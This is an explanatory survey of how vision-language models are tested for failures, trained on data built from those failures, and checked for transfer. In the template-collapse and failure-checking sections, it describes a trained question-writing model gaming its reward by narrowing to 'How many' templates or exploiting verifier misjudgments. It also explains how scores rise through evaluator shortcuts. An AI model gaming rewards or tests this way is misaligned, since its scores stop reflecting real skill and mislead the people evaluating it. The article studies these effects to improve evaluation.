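# Training vision-language models on data aimed at their own failures, and whether the gains transfer

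## How a model is trained on its failures, and what counts as transfer

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. It can describe photographs, read charts and documents, and answer questions about pictures. Some papers call these models large multimodal models or multimodal LLMs. They answer many open-ended questions fluently but still get simple ones wrong, such as whether one object is above or below another, and a given model tends to fail repeatedly on the same kinds of question. One way to correct these failures is to test the model to find them, build new training examples around them, and train the model on those examples. This can raise benchmark scores. *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* (Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2025) reports an increase from 57.0% to 61.3% on OK-VQA, a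 set of questions that need outside knowledge. It is harder to measure whether such a gain extends beyond the questions that produced it.

The idea is older than VLMs. Researchers first applied it to image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Domino (2022) searched for groups of images on which a classifier makes systematic errors, and model patching (2021) used extra training data to correct errors on such groups. Jain and colleagues (2022) used a classifier's failures to guide an image generator. In *SafeFix*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added a VLM to filter the generated images before retraining the classifier on them.

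### What the training changes

A typical VLM has three parts, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the open model LLaVA. An image encoder turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors. A projection maps each vector into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model reads these "visual tokens" together with the question and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the two stages of LLaVA's training. The first stage adjusted only the projection, using captioned images. The second adjusted the projection and some or all of the language model, using instructions with model responses, many of which GPT-4 wrote. Repair starts from a finished model of this kind, called the target model.

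Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example has an input x (the image and the question) and a target answer y. Training adjusts the weights to maximise the sum of log P(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y) over all tokens of all targets. If the question is whether a car is above a skateboard and the target begins with "Yes", the update makes "Yes" more probable, and makes each later token more probable given the tokens before it. Because the target comes with the example, the model can be trained on the right answer even where it would never have produced it.

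Training every weight in a model with billions of weights takes a lot of memory. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns only a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices, so the adjusted matrix is W = W₀ + BA. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, with r much smaller than d or k. For a square matrix of side 4,096 and r = 32, this means training 262,144 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model.

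Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, used LoRA to repair Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8.85 billion parameters. The LoRA weights they trained equal 1.0% of that count, and training took 4.1 hours on one GPU. They did not train the image encoder or the projection, so training could change how the language model uses the visual tokens but not what the encoder extracts from the image.

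Reinforcement learning works without a written-out target. The model produces its own answers, a program or another model gives each one a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more probable. The usual method in this field is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and scores each against the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

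Here rᵢ is the reward of output i and Aᵢ is its advantage. Suppose the model answers the skateboard question eight times, gets it right twice, and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. An older method, PPO, needs a second network to estimate the baseline that GRPO takes from the group. The version that Jia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply to vision-language models in *From Blind Spots to Gains* keeps updates small by capping the benefit from changing any token's probability in one update and by adding a penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from a reference model.

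Under this scoring, if all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that the question then contributes nothing to the update apart from the drift penalty. More generally, Jia and colleagues state that for a question the model answers correctly with probability p, the distance between the starting model and the best model for that reward is at least about p(1 − p)/2β². This bound is largest at p = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so they train only on questions of middling difficulty. GRPO therefore gets no training signal from a model that always mistakes "above" for "below" and a strong one from a model that does so only some of the time, whereas supervised fine-tuning can teach both.

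According to *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a later variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation to reduce a bias, and another, DAPO, filters out questions with no correct sampled answer.

### The loop, step by step

Most methods test a model, collect its failures, diagnose them, generate or retrieve data, filter that data, train the model on it, and retest. For example, a model might confuse "above" and "below", and Qi and Wang's training set includes a photograph in which a car appears above a skateboard.

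The test needs questions with recorded answers, which Qi and Wang generated from the annotations of two photo collections, COCO and GQA. The questions come in minimal pairs, which are two questions about one image that differ in a single factor and have opposite answers. For example, the recorded answer to "Is there a car above a skateboard?" is yes, and the answer to "Is there a car below a skateboard?" is no. A model that answers yes to both gets half its answers right without showing any grasp of the relation, so Qi and Wang count a pair as correct only if both answers are correct.

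If the model answers yes to both, the pair becomes a mined failure. A mined failure is any case where the target model's answer disagrees with the recorded answer, even if the recorded answer is wrong. In a human audit by Qi and Wang, the recorded answer was wrong in 37 of 100 mined failures. Ben Melech Stan and colleagues keep a failure only if a stronger model, GPT-4o, gets the same question right. This should remove many of the cases where the recorded answer is wrong, along with questions that both models get wrong.

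Next, a teacher model usually diagnoses the failures. A teacher is a stronger model that analyses errors or writes new examples. In *Error-driven Data-efficient Large Multimodal Model Tuning*, Yao, Wang and Huang (2024) have the target model write out its reasoning, then feed the steps one at a time to a teacher that cannot see the image and starts with a hint favouring the right answer. The first step that shifts the teacher towards the wrong answer, by a set margin and for long enough, counts as the mistake. In their example about whether two magnets attract or repel, the faulty step misidentifies the facing poles, and the teacher names the missing skill as identifying the poles of a magnet. For the car and the skateboard, the missing skill might be comparing vertical positions in an image.

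Jia and colleagues instead diagnose failures in batches. In each round, they test the model on 200 questions, compute its accuracy in 12 categories such as charts and geometry, and have a teacher summarise the recurring errors. They then give weak categories a larger share of the next round's data. Qi and Wang don't need this step because each question's type already shows which skill it tests.

The training examples can use the original image or newly generated ones. Ben Melech Stan and colleagues have GPT-4o describe the image, explain the error and propose further questions with answers. GPT-4o writes either 10 new questions about the original photograph or 10 descriptions of new pictures, each with a question and answer. An image generator then renders each description 10 times. One failure over a car and a skateboard could yield 100 examples, such as lamps above tables and birds below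 branches. For material that depends on legible text or exact layout, the researchers use real images because image generators often get these wrong. This limit is directly relevant to questions about "above" and "below".

Yao and colleagues selected examples from existing training sets instead of generating new ones. A teacher model labeled each example with the skills it requires, and a word-matching search picked those closest to the missing skill. They also trained on randomly chosen examples, which separates the effect of targeting from the effect of more training. On classifying living things, 100,000 random examples raised accuracy from 79.4% to 91.0%, and the same number of targeted examples raised it to 93.6%. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the random examples added 0.4 points and the targeted ones added 2.7.

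Filtering removes examples with bad answers or unusable pictures. Ben Melech Stan and colleagues have GPT-4o grade each example from 1 to 3 and keep only the 3s. This discarded about 81% of the examples with generated images that came from failures on VizWiz, a collection of photographs by visually impaired people, but only 5% of the examples about real infographics. Qi and Wang use three judge models from different companies, which answer each question from the image. The judges don't see the recorded answer, because a judge that grades a proposed answer can simply agree with it. The car and skateboard example stays in only if a majority answers yes to "above" and a majority answers no to "below".

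Qi and Wang write training targets that give the verdict first and then the fact, such as "No, in the image, a car is above a skateboard, not below it." The test scores the first word, so training acts on it directly. They mix these pairs one to one with replay, which consists of general examples that help the model keep its earlier abilities. For two-thirds of the replay examples, the target is the model's own response from before this training.

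The model then takes a new test. Some methods repeat the process, using the new failures to start another round. Jia and colleagues run three rounds. How much the new score means depends on which questions are in the test.

### Five levels of test

Transfer means that the model improves on questions, images, formats or tasks other than those the targeted data came from. The tests below are listed from easiest to hardest, each with an example for the model that confuses "above" and "below".

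| Test | Content in the above/below case | What could raise the score without the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The mined failures themselves | The same car and skateboard | Memorised answers, and everything in the next row |
| 2. Held-out failures from the same source | Other photographs and objects from the same question generator, on which the model also failed | Second attempts that happen to succeed, wording cues, shared label errors |
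| 3. Unconditioned questions from that source | Above/below pairs from the generator, whether or not the model failed them | Wording cues, shared label errors |
| 4. Other benchmarks of the same skill | Someone else's photographs, wording and labels, still about vertical position | Answer format, related training data |
| 5. Tasks and formats never targeted | Chart reading, or choosing between two images | Answer format, general effects of more training |

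Repair accuracy is the share of held-out mined failures that the model answers correctly after training. It shows that the model has done more than memorise, provided the images are also new. Qi and Wang ensure this by splitting their data so that no photograph appears in both the training and held-out sets. Repair accuracy can detect almost no regressions, meaning questions the model answered correctly before training and wrongly after it, because the held-out set contains only questions the model originally got wrong.

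An unconditioned test uses questions chosen regardless of whether the model failed them, so its score reflects both repairs and regressions. Qi and Wang built such a test from 747 pairs, which one of the two researchers labelled from the images alone, without seeing the generator's answers. Ben Melech Stan and colleagues also used an unconditioned test. They collected failures from OK-VQA's training questions and scored the model on the benchmark's separate evaluation questions, both hard and easy. Both tests share a source with the training data, so they can show only a narrow kind of transfer.

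Evidence for broader transfer comes from outside benchmarks and tasks that the training did not target. Jia and colleagues draw their diagnostic questions from one pool and report results on eleven public benchmarks. Some of these are close to the weaknesses they diagnosed and some are not, so an average over all eleven mixes two kinds of evidence. Training that corrects a model's confusion of "above" and "below" should raise its score on another spatial benchmark, but there is no particular reason to expect better chart reading, where an unchanged score is a good result.

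### Why failures seem to improve without training

Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions. It always gets 700 right, always gets 100 wrong, and guesses on the remaining 200 at even odds, so its accuracy is about 80%. Mining its failures collects the 100 questions it always gets wrong and about 100 that it guessed wrong, for a total of about 200. If the model answers those 200 again with no training in between, it will guess right on about 50 of them, which is a "repair" of 25%.

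The model has not improved, because about 100 of the 800 recorded successes were lucky guesses and about 50 of those now fail, leaving accuracy on the full 1,000 at about 80%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean (unrelated to the regressions above), and it appears whenever someone selects cases for a bad result and then measures them again. Holding failures out of training does not remove the effect, since the held-out failures were selected the same way. Asking every question twice and keeping only those the model fails both times reduces it. About 150 questions remain, and the model passes about 25 of them (17%) on the third attempt. It is more direct to give the untrained model the same retest and report its score next to the trained model's.

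This can happen even when the model does not guess at random. Qi and Wang score each question deterministically, by comparing the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No", so under the original instruction the untrained model fails all 1,500 of their held-out failure pairs again. They mined the pairs with an instruction to answer in one word, and when they tested with a slightly different instruction, to rely on what is visible, the untrained model passed 10.0% of them. The wrong answers that flipped had mostly been close calls, with a median probability of about 62% against 38%, although a tenth had been much firmer.

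When Qi and Wang also reworded the questions, the untrained model passed 25.1% of them. Selection may not explain all of those passes, because the rewording also changed the false number in the counting questions, and the model passed 57.7% of those.

### How a score can rise without the skill

Overfitting to the evaluator means scoring higher by fitting the templates, labels, judge model or answer parser used for scoring, without gaining the skill. Testing on new examples reveals ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples, but it usually misses overfitting to the evaluator because the evaluator stays the same. The first four routes below are forms of overfitting to the evaluator, while the last two come from the choice of test and how often researchers consult it.

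- Training and test questions share templates. A program that writes both leaves habits of wording in both, and some of them predict the answer. Qi and Wang's generator used the singular only when it asked about a count of one, so a model could do well on counting by answering yes to singular questions and no to plural ones. Such a cue is a shortcut: it predicts the answer without the skill.

- The labels are wrong in a consistent way. If the annotations repeat an error, the error is in the training targets and in the answer key too, and a model that learns it scores higher while describing pictures less accurately.

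- The same model generates and judges. GPT-4o both wrote and graded the examples of Ben Melech Stan and colleagues, so a misreading of "above" on its part could have passed straight through the filter. Three of the researchers did check 200 examples by hand and gave the answers 2.78 out of 3 on average. Jia and colleagues report quality ratings of 4.74 to 4.96 out of 5 for their generated questions, but the three models that gave the ratings were among the four that ran the generating system.

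- The parser changes its verdict on the same knowledge. Official scoring programs often look for a bare option letter and mark a correct full sentence wrong. On MMBench, a general multiple-choice benchmark, Qi and Wang's trained model gained 6.5 points with the official parser, which had failed on 7.4% of the untrained model's responses and only 1.2% of the trained model's. When a language model extracted the answers instead, the scores were 85.6% before training and 85.3% after.

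- The training data come from the tested benchmark's own family. Examples built from a benchmark's training questions carry over its topics, its answer length and its annotators' preferences, all of which help on its test questions. Kinship is no guarantee of a gain, though. When Ben Melech Stan and colleagues added 9,009 real OK-VQA training questions in place of their generated ones, the OK-VQA score fell to 54.3%.

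- Researchers choose among many recipes on one test set. With 1,500 questions and an accuracy near 80%, chance alone moves a score by about one point. If ten recipes are equally good and their errors independent, the best-looking one will on average exceed its true level by about 1.6 points. Qi and Wang made their choices on one set of held-out failures and then, with the recipe fixed, ran the finished model on a second set. It repaired 82.8% of the first and 82.9% of the second, so in their case the repeated choices did little harm.

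## Studies that search for failures automatically

A fixed benchmark can reveal only the failures its makers thought to test for. Several groups have instead built systems that generate new questions or images, try them on a target model and keep the ones it gets wrong. These failures could be used as training data, but the studies focus mainly on finding them, and most of their results come from target models whose weights stay fixed.

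The simplest method is to prompt a strong model for hard questions. *ConMe* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4V and four weaker open models describe each image. Given all the descriptions, GPT-4V then wrote questions about details the weaker models had missed, each with a right answer and wrong alternatives. Given the weaker models' answers, it wrote a second round meant to be harder. The researchers discarded every item that all four weaker models got right, which left 24,347 items about 919 images.

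LLaVA 1.6, one of the four, scored 57.5% on these items, against 89.2% on SugarCrepe, the older benchmark that supplied the images. Most of that drop came from the filtering, since the model scored about 80% on the whole second round before any items were discarded. Two open models that had no part in the filtering fell by 12.3 and 15.4 points, which is a fairer estimate of how much harder the new questions are.

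### Training the questioner

GPT-4V's weights stay fixed throughout ConMe, so it can adapt only to what is in its prompt. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, train the model that writes the questions. This questioner, a small VLM, looks at an image and writes questions, which the target model answers. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking, acts as verifier and judges both the question and the answer. Only the questioner's weights change, through GRPO. The questions have no recorded answers, so an answer counts as a failure if the verifier, looking at the image, judges it to be wrong.

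Each question earns the questioner a reward:

R = a · (S + L) · V · (1 − C) − b · (1 − V)

- V, validity, is 1 if the question is grammatical, asks one self-contained thing, needs the image and has an unambiguous answer. Otherwise it is 0.
- C is 1 if the target answered correctly, so the factor (1 − C) pays only for wrong answers.
- S, semantic diversity, is 1 minus the similarity between this question and the closest question that the target has already failed on the same image. A sentence-embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors, measures the similarity.
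- L, lexical diversity, is 1/(1 + n), where n counts the stored questions, across all images, that open with the same two tokens, such as "How many".
- The last term is a penalty for an invalid question. The weights a and b are constants.

For example, the questioner is given a street scene with a train and writes "How many traffic lights are left of the train?" The verifier accepts the question and judges the target's answer, three, to be wrong. If the closest earlier failure on this image has a similarity of 0.6, then S is 0.4. If three stored questions begin with "How many", L is 0.25. With a and b set to 1, the reward is 0.65. The reward would have been 0 if the target had answered correctly, and −1 if the picture had no train.

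If the questioner repeats the question word for word and the target fails again, S is 0 because the question exactly matches a stored failure, and L falls to 0.2. Once 99 stored questions begin with "How many", L is 0.01. The reward for repeating the question therefore keeps shrinking, which pushes the questioner towards other subjects and phrasings.

Jain and colleagues ran the search on Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 COCO photographs. In the main comparison, the 3B version of Qwen2.5-VL was both questioner and target. Gemini 3 Flash, which was not used in training, did the final scoring, so overfitting to the verifier would not raise the reported numbers.

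| Source of questions | Valid | Failures among valid questions | Variety of openings | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained questioner | 83.7% | 32.2% | 0.30 | 109 |
| ConMe prompting | 76.6% | 39.9% | 0.30 | 107 |
| Reinforcement learning, full reward | 83.4% | 47.6% | 0.53 | 126 |
| Same, without the penalty | 75.8% | 47.5% | 0.56 | 123 |
| Same, without lexical diversity | 87.2% | 56.5% | 0.19 | 118 |
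| Same, without either diversity term | 89.7% | 66.7% | 0.16 | 108 |

When the questioner was trained with the full reward, the target failed 47.6% of valid questions, up from 32.2% with the untrained questioner. ConMe's two-round prompting, the best method without reinforcement learning, reached 39.9%. It also produced more invalid questions, so the gap is slightly wider when all questions are counted. About 40% of the trained questioner's questions were valid and answered incorrectly by the target, against 31% of ConMe's. However, this comparison used the 3B model to write the questions, while the original ConMe used GPT-4V. The result shows that training helps a small questioner more than prompting does, but not how well a much stronger model would do with prompting alone.

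The other two measures need more careful interpretation. The variety score measures how evenly the questions spread over different two-word openings, which is almost exactly what the lexical term rewards, so some of the gain comes directly from that reward. The skill count comes from language models that label the abilities each valid question requires, including questions the target answered correctly, so it describes what the questioner asked about. In their conclusion, Jain and colleagues present 126 against 109 as 16% more failures, but these figures count skills.

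### Template collapse, and what the questions would teach

The version with neither diversity term has the highest failure rate in the table, 66.7%, and the most valid questions, but its questions had narrowed to a few templates. Jain and colleagues give the example of a questioner that asks only "How many..." questions because it has learned that the target often gets them wrong.

Restoring the semantic term alone did little to vary the phrasing, because a questioner can ask "How many" about a new object every time and still count as semantically varied. The lexical term made the openings more varied but lowered the failure rate by nine points. Its effect depended on what counted as the same opening. When the researchers compared only the first token, the failure rate went back up to 64.0% and the variety score fell to 0.16. A failure rate from such a search is therefore hard to interpret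 without a description of the questions behind it. Raising the number of questions per image from one to four involved a similar trade-off, increasing the number of skills covered from 78 to 137 but lowering the target's failure rate from 49.4% to 42.8%.

Other searches use different methods to stay broad. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tests text-only models, splits a fixed budget between generating questions on topics unlike those already covered and making small changes to existing questions to see whether a failure recurs. The system in *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) keeps a written catalogue of the target model's weaknesses, which a teacher model uses to write new probes. Over successive rounds, the system rewrote all of the researchers' original entries and added types of failure they had not listed, including refusals and gibberish arithmetic.

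Collapse matters more for training than for diagnosis. Suppose the target tends to undercount, and the search returns only counting questions that the target got wrong. Most of the correct answers will then be higher than the target's original answers. Fine-tuning could raise the score by making the target increase every count slightly, without making it any better at finding the objects. The score would also rise on held-out questions from the same questioner. The harm would show up only in scenes that the target used to count correctly.

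Yes/no questions carry the same risk. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *FuzzingRL*, trained a similar questioner and noticed that models lean towards "yes" on some binary questions. When such a model gets a yes/no question wrong, the correct answer will mostly be "no", so training it only on these failures could teach it to favour "no" instead. Minimal pairs guard against this, as does adding questions that the target model already gets right.

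The more varied questions have a different drawback. As training went on, Jain and colleagues' questioner stopped naming objects and began to describe them by position, and later by texture or shape. One example asks which traffic light stands directly left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. They present this as multi-step reasoning, and it may well be, but it is hard to say what a correct answer would look like. It also fits poorly with the rule that a valid question asks only one thing. A model trained on many such questions would practise decoding roundabout descriptions, which helps only to the extent that users write that way.

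These questions also lack the written answers that supervised fine-tuning needs, and a verifier that can detect a mistake cannot always correct it. Reinforcement learning could use the verifier's judgments directly as rewards, but any errors in those judgments would then make the rewards wrong too.

A high failure rate also does not mean that training would lower it. This study did not test that, because the target model was frozen throughout. If the model misreads a distant street sign because its image encoder has lost the lettering, fine-tuning only the language model will not help it read the sign. Its score might still rise because it could learn which words usually appear on signs.

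### How researchers check that a failure is real

Every search of this kind is biased towards false failures, in which the target model answers correctly but the verifier marks the answer wrong. The questioner gets the same reward for these as for real failures, so if it finds questions that the verifier misjudges, it will learn to write more of them. The verifier's error rate may therefore be higher among the discovered failures than on ordinary questions.

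Jain and colleagues checked their final judge, Gemini, against crowd workers, with five annotations per example. Gemini and the workers agreed on 80% of 2,000 validity judgements and 75% of 1,200 failure judgements. The researchers call this strong agreement, but a coin flip would agree half the time on a yes/no judgement, and 75% agreement could still include many errors. If the human raters are always right and Gemini errs equally often on correct and incorrect answers, it would flag 476 failures in 1,000 valid questions, and about 137 of those (29%) would be correct answers.

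The real proportion could be higher or lower, since raters make mistakes too. Errors spread this evenly would obscure differences between methods, so they would not explain the trained questioner's lead, but errors concentrated on its more convoluted questions could. Jain and colleagues report that their human study confirms the additional failures are genuine. Even so, a collection in which a quarter of the entries are false can be used to rank search methods correctly, though a model trained on it would learn from every false entry.

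When Huang and colleagues reviewed ConMe's items by hand, they found errors in about 20%. They continued until they had 1,000 correct items, on which seven models averaged 64.8% accuracy, close to their 65.3% on the full set. They conclude that the errors are largely independent of the models' mistakes, which makes the benchmark usable for comparing models, but about one in five examples would still be faulty if it were used as training data. GPT-4V, which wrote the questions and answers, scored only 80.1% on them.

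One remedy is to send doubtful cases to people. Xu and colleagues have GPT-4o judge each answer five times and accept its verdict only if at least four of the runs agree and those runs all report confidence of 0.90 or more. A human decides the rest. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on 88.1% of the cases that passed this filter and 61.1% of those that did not. Its stated confidence is therefore informative, but about one in eight accepted verdicts still differed from the human one.

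Agreement among several models is another possible check. In *Differences That Matter*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) treat disagreement with a group of reference models as a failure. They examined 1,000 such cases by hand and found that 81.3% were real failures. A majority vote among one model's own answers is a weaker check. In *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026) report a human evaluation of 500 generated questions, in which 24% of majority-vote labels were wrong, as were 18% of the labels from a model judge. In their alternative, the model turns the image into a structured record, such as a list of objects and their relations or a table of a chart's values. A fixed program then writes a question from the record and computes the answer. Human raters judged 94% of those answers correct, but the range of questions is narrower because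 the program can only use what the record contains.

Two studies searched for object hallucinations, in which a model reports an object that isn't there. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) searched a web-scale image collection for photographs that lead a VLM to answer yes when asked whether it can see a given object. To confirm that the object was absent, they used an object detector, a model built to locate named things in pictures, and discarded any image where it showed even slight confidence that the object was there. This rule threw away many genuine failures to avoid including images that did contain the object. Because the collection held billions of images, they still found more than 950,000 that met the rule, in over 19,000 clusters of similar scenes.

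In *GHOST*, Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of detector on images they generated. They adjusted a photograph's embedding until the target model was likely to answer "yes" when asked whether an absent object was present, then had an image generator render the result. In one case, the stem of a banana came to resemble the edge of a knife, and several models reported a knife. The method produced images that fooled Qwen2.5-VL from 2,816 of 9,423 starting images. In a human evaluation, 89% of responses agreed that the object was absent. Some of the other 11% may reflect real ambiguity, since the method deliberately adds misleading cues. Both groups also fine-tuned models on their images and reported fewer hallucinations. The correct answer for every failure of this type is "no", so a training set also needs images that contain the object.

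ProbeLLM, which tests text-only models, uses only questions with a definite answer and can check answers with web searches and by running code. Most questions about a photograph can't be checked this way, so the searches on images depend heavily on other models, which have weaknesses of their own. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) planted known errors in descriptions and generated images, such as a bright moon in the description of a daytime scene, and found that VLMs used as judges missed some of them.

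When every model gets a question wrong, the answer key may be wrong. *DatBench* (2026) gives a judge the image, the question and the recorded answer for each item that no leading model got right, and asks whether the recorded answer is at fault. The judge is told to reject the item when in doubt, which partly offsets the risk that seeing the recorded answer will sway the judge.

### Whether models fail on the same things

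Jain and colleagues found that three target models shared some failures but not others, so one training set may not serve every model equally well. The targets were the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL and the 8B version of Qwen3-VL. With the 3B questioner, the targets failed 47.6%, 44.6% and 29.4% of valid questions, respectively. All three had trouble recognising signs, with failure rates of 57.5%, 49.2% and 49.9%, and the rates for logos were nearly the same. Failure rates for spotting fine-grained differences varied more, from 58.2% for the smallest target to 12.2% for the largest.

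Chance probably exaggerates some of these contrasts, because the researchers list the categories with the largest differences out of about a hundred, and a category needed only 21 questions to count as a skill. One contrast, on questions about which things are next to each other, holds up across questioners. The 8B target failed about 16% of these questions whether the questioner had 3 or 7 billion parameters, while the two smaller targets failed between 46% and 51%. But on questions about user interfaces, the 8B target failed 23.5% of the smaller questioner's questions and 50.0% of the larger one's, so a skill may look solved only because the questions were easy.

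All three targets come from one developer, so they may share failures because they share training data. The other searches cover a wider range of models. Images that GHOST made to fool Qwen2.5-VL also fooled GPT-4o 66.5% of the time, and the hallucinations that DASH found also transferred to seven other VLMs. In FuzzingRL, four rounds of training the questioner cut the accuracy of its target, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, from 86.6% to 65.5%. On questions from the same questioner, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B scored 69.6%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 78.7% and GPT-4o 83.9%, while people answered all of them correctly.

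With further training, the FuzzingRL questioner kept getting better at finding questions its target model answered wrongly, but its effect on other models levelled off after about the fourth round and sometimes declined, so Xu and colleagues stopped there. Early rounds of a search therefore seem to find weaknesses that many models share, while later rounds find more that are specific to one model. A set of questions made for one model is a reasonable starting point for another, provided that someone first tests the new model on it. The 8B Qwen model, for instance, already answers most questions about adjacent objects correctly.

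## Before-and-after studies of supervised fine-tuning

Most of the searches above left the target model unchanged. For two systems, researchers have published detailed comparisons of benchmark scores with and without training on the failures. One system starts from the training questions of existing benchmarks, and the other trains a model to invent new questions and images. Both raised most of the scores the researchers checked. The researchers attribute the gains to targeting the model's own weaknesses. But the answers in the training data came from other, mostly stronger models, and training on such answers could help even without a search for failures.

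### Examples written from LLaVA's failures

Ben Melech Stan and colleagues released their study in April 2025 and published an expanded version in March 2026 at AAAI, a large AI conference. They studied the failures of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has about seven billion parameters, on questions that GPT-4o answered correctly. The questions came from the training sets of four benchmarks: VizWiz, OK-VQA, ScienceQA and InfoVQA (which asks about text-heavy infographics).

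In one example, the question is "What colors are in this sweater?" and the recorded answer is pink, green and white, but LLaVA answered "Pink". GPT-4o attributed the error to LLaVA attending to the dominant colour and overlooking the pattern on the upper part of the sweater. It then proposed related questions, such as which patterns appear on runway outfits and which colours and techniques appear in an abstract painting. One variant of the prompt required scenes from entirely different domains, so a failure involving an umbrella shaped like a sock monkey could lead to a question about the Taj Mahal. Other variants specified a format, such as multiple choice, true/false or a brief answer.

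Five annotators gave 209 of these error explanations an average rating of 2.81 out of 3, so the explanations are at least plausible, but they are still guesses made after the fact. "Pink" is incomplete rather than false, and LLaVA may have detected the other colours but given a short answer. Training on new examples with longer lists of colours would correct the answer in either case, so it is hard to tell whether the training improved the model's perception or made its answers longer.

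After filtering, the researchers had 553,992 examples, 42% with real images and 58% with generated ones. The largest run in their main results used 124,922 of them. In these runs, they repeated the second stage of LLaVA's training, starting from the text model Vicuna-7B and an already trained projection rather than from the finished LLaVA. They trained the baseline model on 624,610 general image conversations and each comparison model on the same conversations plus the added examples, so the general conversations served as a large amount of replay data.

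| Benchmark | No added data | Real training examples added | Same number of synthetic examples | Largest synthetic set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoVQA | 26.7 | 31.6 (10,074 examples) | 30.8 | 34.3 (86,000 examples) |
| ScienceQA | 70.7 | 70.0 (5,585) | 71.8 | 73.0 (21,984) |
| OK-VQA | 57.0 | 54.3 (9,009) | 61.3 | 61.5 (124,922) |

With equal numbers of examples, synthetic data beat each benchmark's own training data on OK-VQA and ScienceQA and fell slightly short on InfoVQA. The OK-VQA result is the most striking because the 9,009 synthetic examples came from only 607 failures. Ben Melech Stan and colleagues describe it as a 13% boost, which matches the gap between the models trained on synthetic and real data. The gain over the baseline is 4.3 points, or 7.5%.

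Real data was also a weak baseline here, because LLaVA-1.5's standard training mixture already includes the OK-VQA training questions, so adding them again mostly repeated them. On ScienceQA, which is not in that mixture, training on the synthetic examples scored 1.8 points higher than training on the real ones.

The OK-VQA score barely moved after the first 9,009 examples, even when the researchers added nearly fourteen times as many. A model can learn a benchmark's preferred style of answer from a few thousand examples, but data built around 607 questions is less likely to teach it much of the outside knowledge that OK-VQA requires. The early plateau therefore fits a change in style better than a gain in knowledge, though it doesn't prove that style was the cause. The InfoVQA score, by contrast, was still improving at 86,000 examples.

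### Smaller changes on other benchmarks

In the 2025 version, Ben Melech Stan and colleagues also tested benchmarks from which they had drawn no failures. Scores rose from 52.3 to 52.5 on MMBench, from 47.0 to 47.4 on TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, and from 36.4 to 37.4 on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. MMMU's usual validation set has 900 questions, so one point is nine questions. These changes support the researchers' statement that the training did no damage elsewhere, but they are too small to support the stronger claim, in the conclusion of the AAAI version, that it brought improvements.

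The AAAI version adds five more tests. The largest gain was on HalluB, a hallucination benchmark, from 40.6 to 47.4. The score on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are present, rose from 86.8 to 87.2, and the score on a set of open-ended questions about COCO photographs rose from 85.3 to 86.9. Scores on the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 10.6 to 11.7 and from 24.9 to 26.6. The rise on all five tests is some evidence of improvement, but the researchers give one score per model and no spread across repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much two runs with the same data would differ.

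The amount of replay mattered a great deal. In a separate experiment, Ben Melech Stan and colleagues trained the finished LLaVA further on the synthetic mixture alone. InfoVQA rose from 26.4 to 32.4 and ScienceQA from 70.8 to 73.2, but OK-VQA fell from 57.1 to 45.8. Almost the same examples had raised OK-VQA by about four points when mixed with general data.

They repeated this with 9,009 examples for OK-VQA only. The model scored 48.2 after training on synthetic examples, a drop of about nine points, and 41.1 after training on real ones, a drop of 16. The researchers attribute the larger drop to possible overfitting on the real data. But the real examples were the benchmark's own training questions, so the training procedure is a more likely cause than the content of the examples. The researchers had kept the settings of the full training run, which may have been too aggressive for a finished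 model and a small dataset.

A test limited to the repaired failures would miss such losses. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, used for Xiaomi's text-reading model. The developers keep each source image, its near-duplicates and any synthetic variants on the same side of the split between training and validation data. They judge each batch of failure-driven data on a fixed set of hard cases and run a second evaluation to check for regressions on everything else.

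### A 57-point gain on one recognition test

Ben Melech Stan and colleagues also tested whether they could repair one type of failure at a time. They converted GPT-4o's error explanations into vectors and grouped them into eight clusters. The largest, "incomplete context understanding", contained 24% of the explanations, and "object recognition failure" contained 10.8%. They then added 10,579 object-recognition examples derived from VizWiz to the general data and repeated the second stage of training. They tested the model on six image-classification datasets rewritten as multiple-choice questions.

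| Dataset | Content | Without the added data | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small pictures of vehicles and animals | 82.1 | 81.2 |
| Food-101 | Dishes | 13.4 | 13.2 |
| iNaturalist | Plant and animal species | 20.6 | 52.0 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 75.1 | 80.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Items of clothing | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Oxford-Pets, two choices | Cats and dogs | 39.6 | 96.4 |

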